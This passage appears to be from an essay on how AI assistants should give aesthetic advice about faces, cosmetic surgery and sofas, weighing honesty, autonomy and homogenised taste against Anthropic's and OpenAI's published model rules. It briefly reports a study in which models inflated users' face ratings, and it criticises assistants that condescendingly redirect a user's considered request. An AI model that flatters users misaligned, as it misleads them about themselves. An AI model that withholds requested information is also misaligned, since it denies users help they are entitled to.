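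This caution can become condescending. A woman who has wanted a smaller nose for fifteen years and has thought carefully about why doesn't need an assistant to suggest new glasses instead. It should tell her what surgery can achieve, what can go wrong and how surgeons' opinions differ. The right reply depends on how she came to ask, which the assistant can't tell from a single selfie. Some advice, though, isn't about taste. If she mentions that a mole has changed shape, the assistant should tell her to see a doctor, whatever else she asked.

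### "Which sofa suits this room?"

Much of choosing a sofa involves questions with correct answers. A 230 cm sofa won't fit along a 210 cm wall, and a cat may ruin velvet. The user can defer to the assistant on these questions without losing anything, because she only needs the right answer. She may also not care about furniture and want to spend her Saturday on something else, and the assistant can serve that preference too.

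Someone who enjoys furnishing a room needs different help. The assistant could show her a low green sofa and a high-backed brown one, explain how each would affect the light and the space, and let her work out which she likes. If it just names the best one, she doesn't get to do the choosing she was looking forward to.

A dull sofa harms its owner much less than an unnecessary operation would, and few people feel ashamed because their neighbours have a nicer one. The loss of variety is therefore a larger part of the concern with sofas. If a million people ask for something "warm and modern" and all get the same cream sofa, each may be happy with it even though their homes become more alike. Recommending equally suitable sofas at random would preserve some variety, and hardly anyone would object, since taste in sofas is less personal than taste in one's own face.

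### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic released the current form of Claude's constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI updated its Model Spec in December 2025. Both documents cover much of what matters in aesthetic advice, though neither is mainly about taste.

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to flatter people. Anthropic is unusually strict about honesty and doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, such as pretending to like a disappointing present. OpenAI's default is that the assistant shouldn't mislead users, and when they ask for criticism it should be a firm sounding board, not a source of easy praise. Whatever their cause, the inflated face ratings that Grandas and colleagues found give users a false impression, which fits badly with these aims. However, the Claude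 model in that study was older than Anthropic's constitution.

Anthropic allows users to ask for blunt feedback without the usual tact. If someone uploads a selfie and asks for a harsh rating, the honesty rule still applies, so bluntness should change the wording without lowering the score.

The companies protect autonomy in somewhat different ways. Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, and accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants working code rather than a programming lesson. This is close to the endorsement view and has the same weakness, since a person who has come to rely on Claude for every outfit may endorse that too. OpenAI puts more weight on the process of influence. Its assistant shouldn't steer users to pursue its own agenda, for example by hiding relevant facts or stressing only one side. But a model that has learned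 to favor smooth skin from its training data has no agenda in the ordinary sense, and it could still steer many people toward that preference.

Anthropic addresses the danger of making people alike more directly. It says that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and it asks Claude to be wary of reducing the world's diversity. OpenAI's safeguards apply mainly to individual conversations, in which the assistant should present different viewpoints fairly and leave the decision to the user. An assistant could do this in every conversation and still suggest the same sofa to everyone. Neither company sets a measurable limit on how often its models may give the same aesthetic advice to different people.
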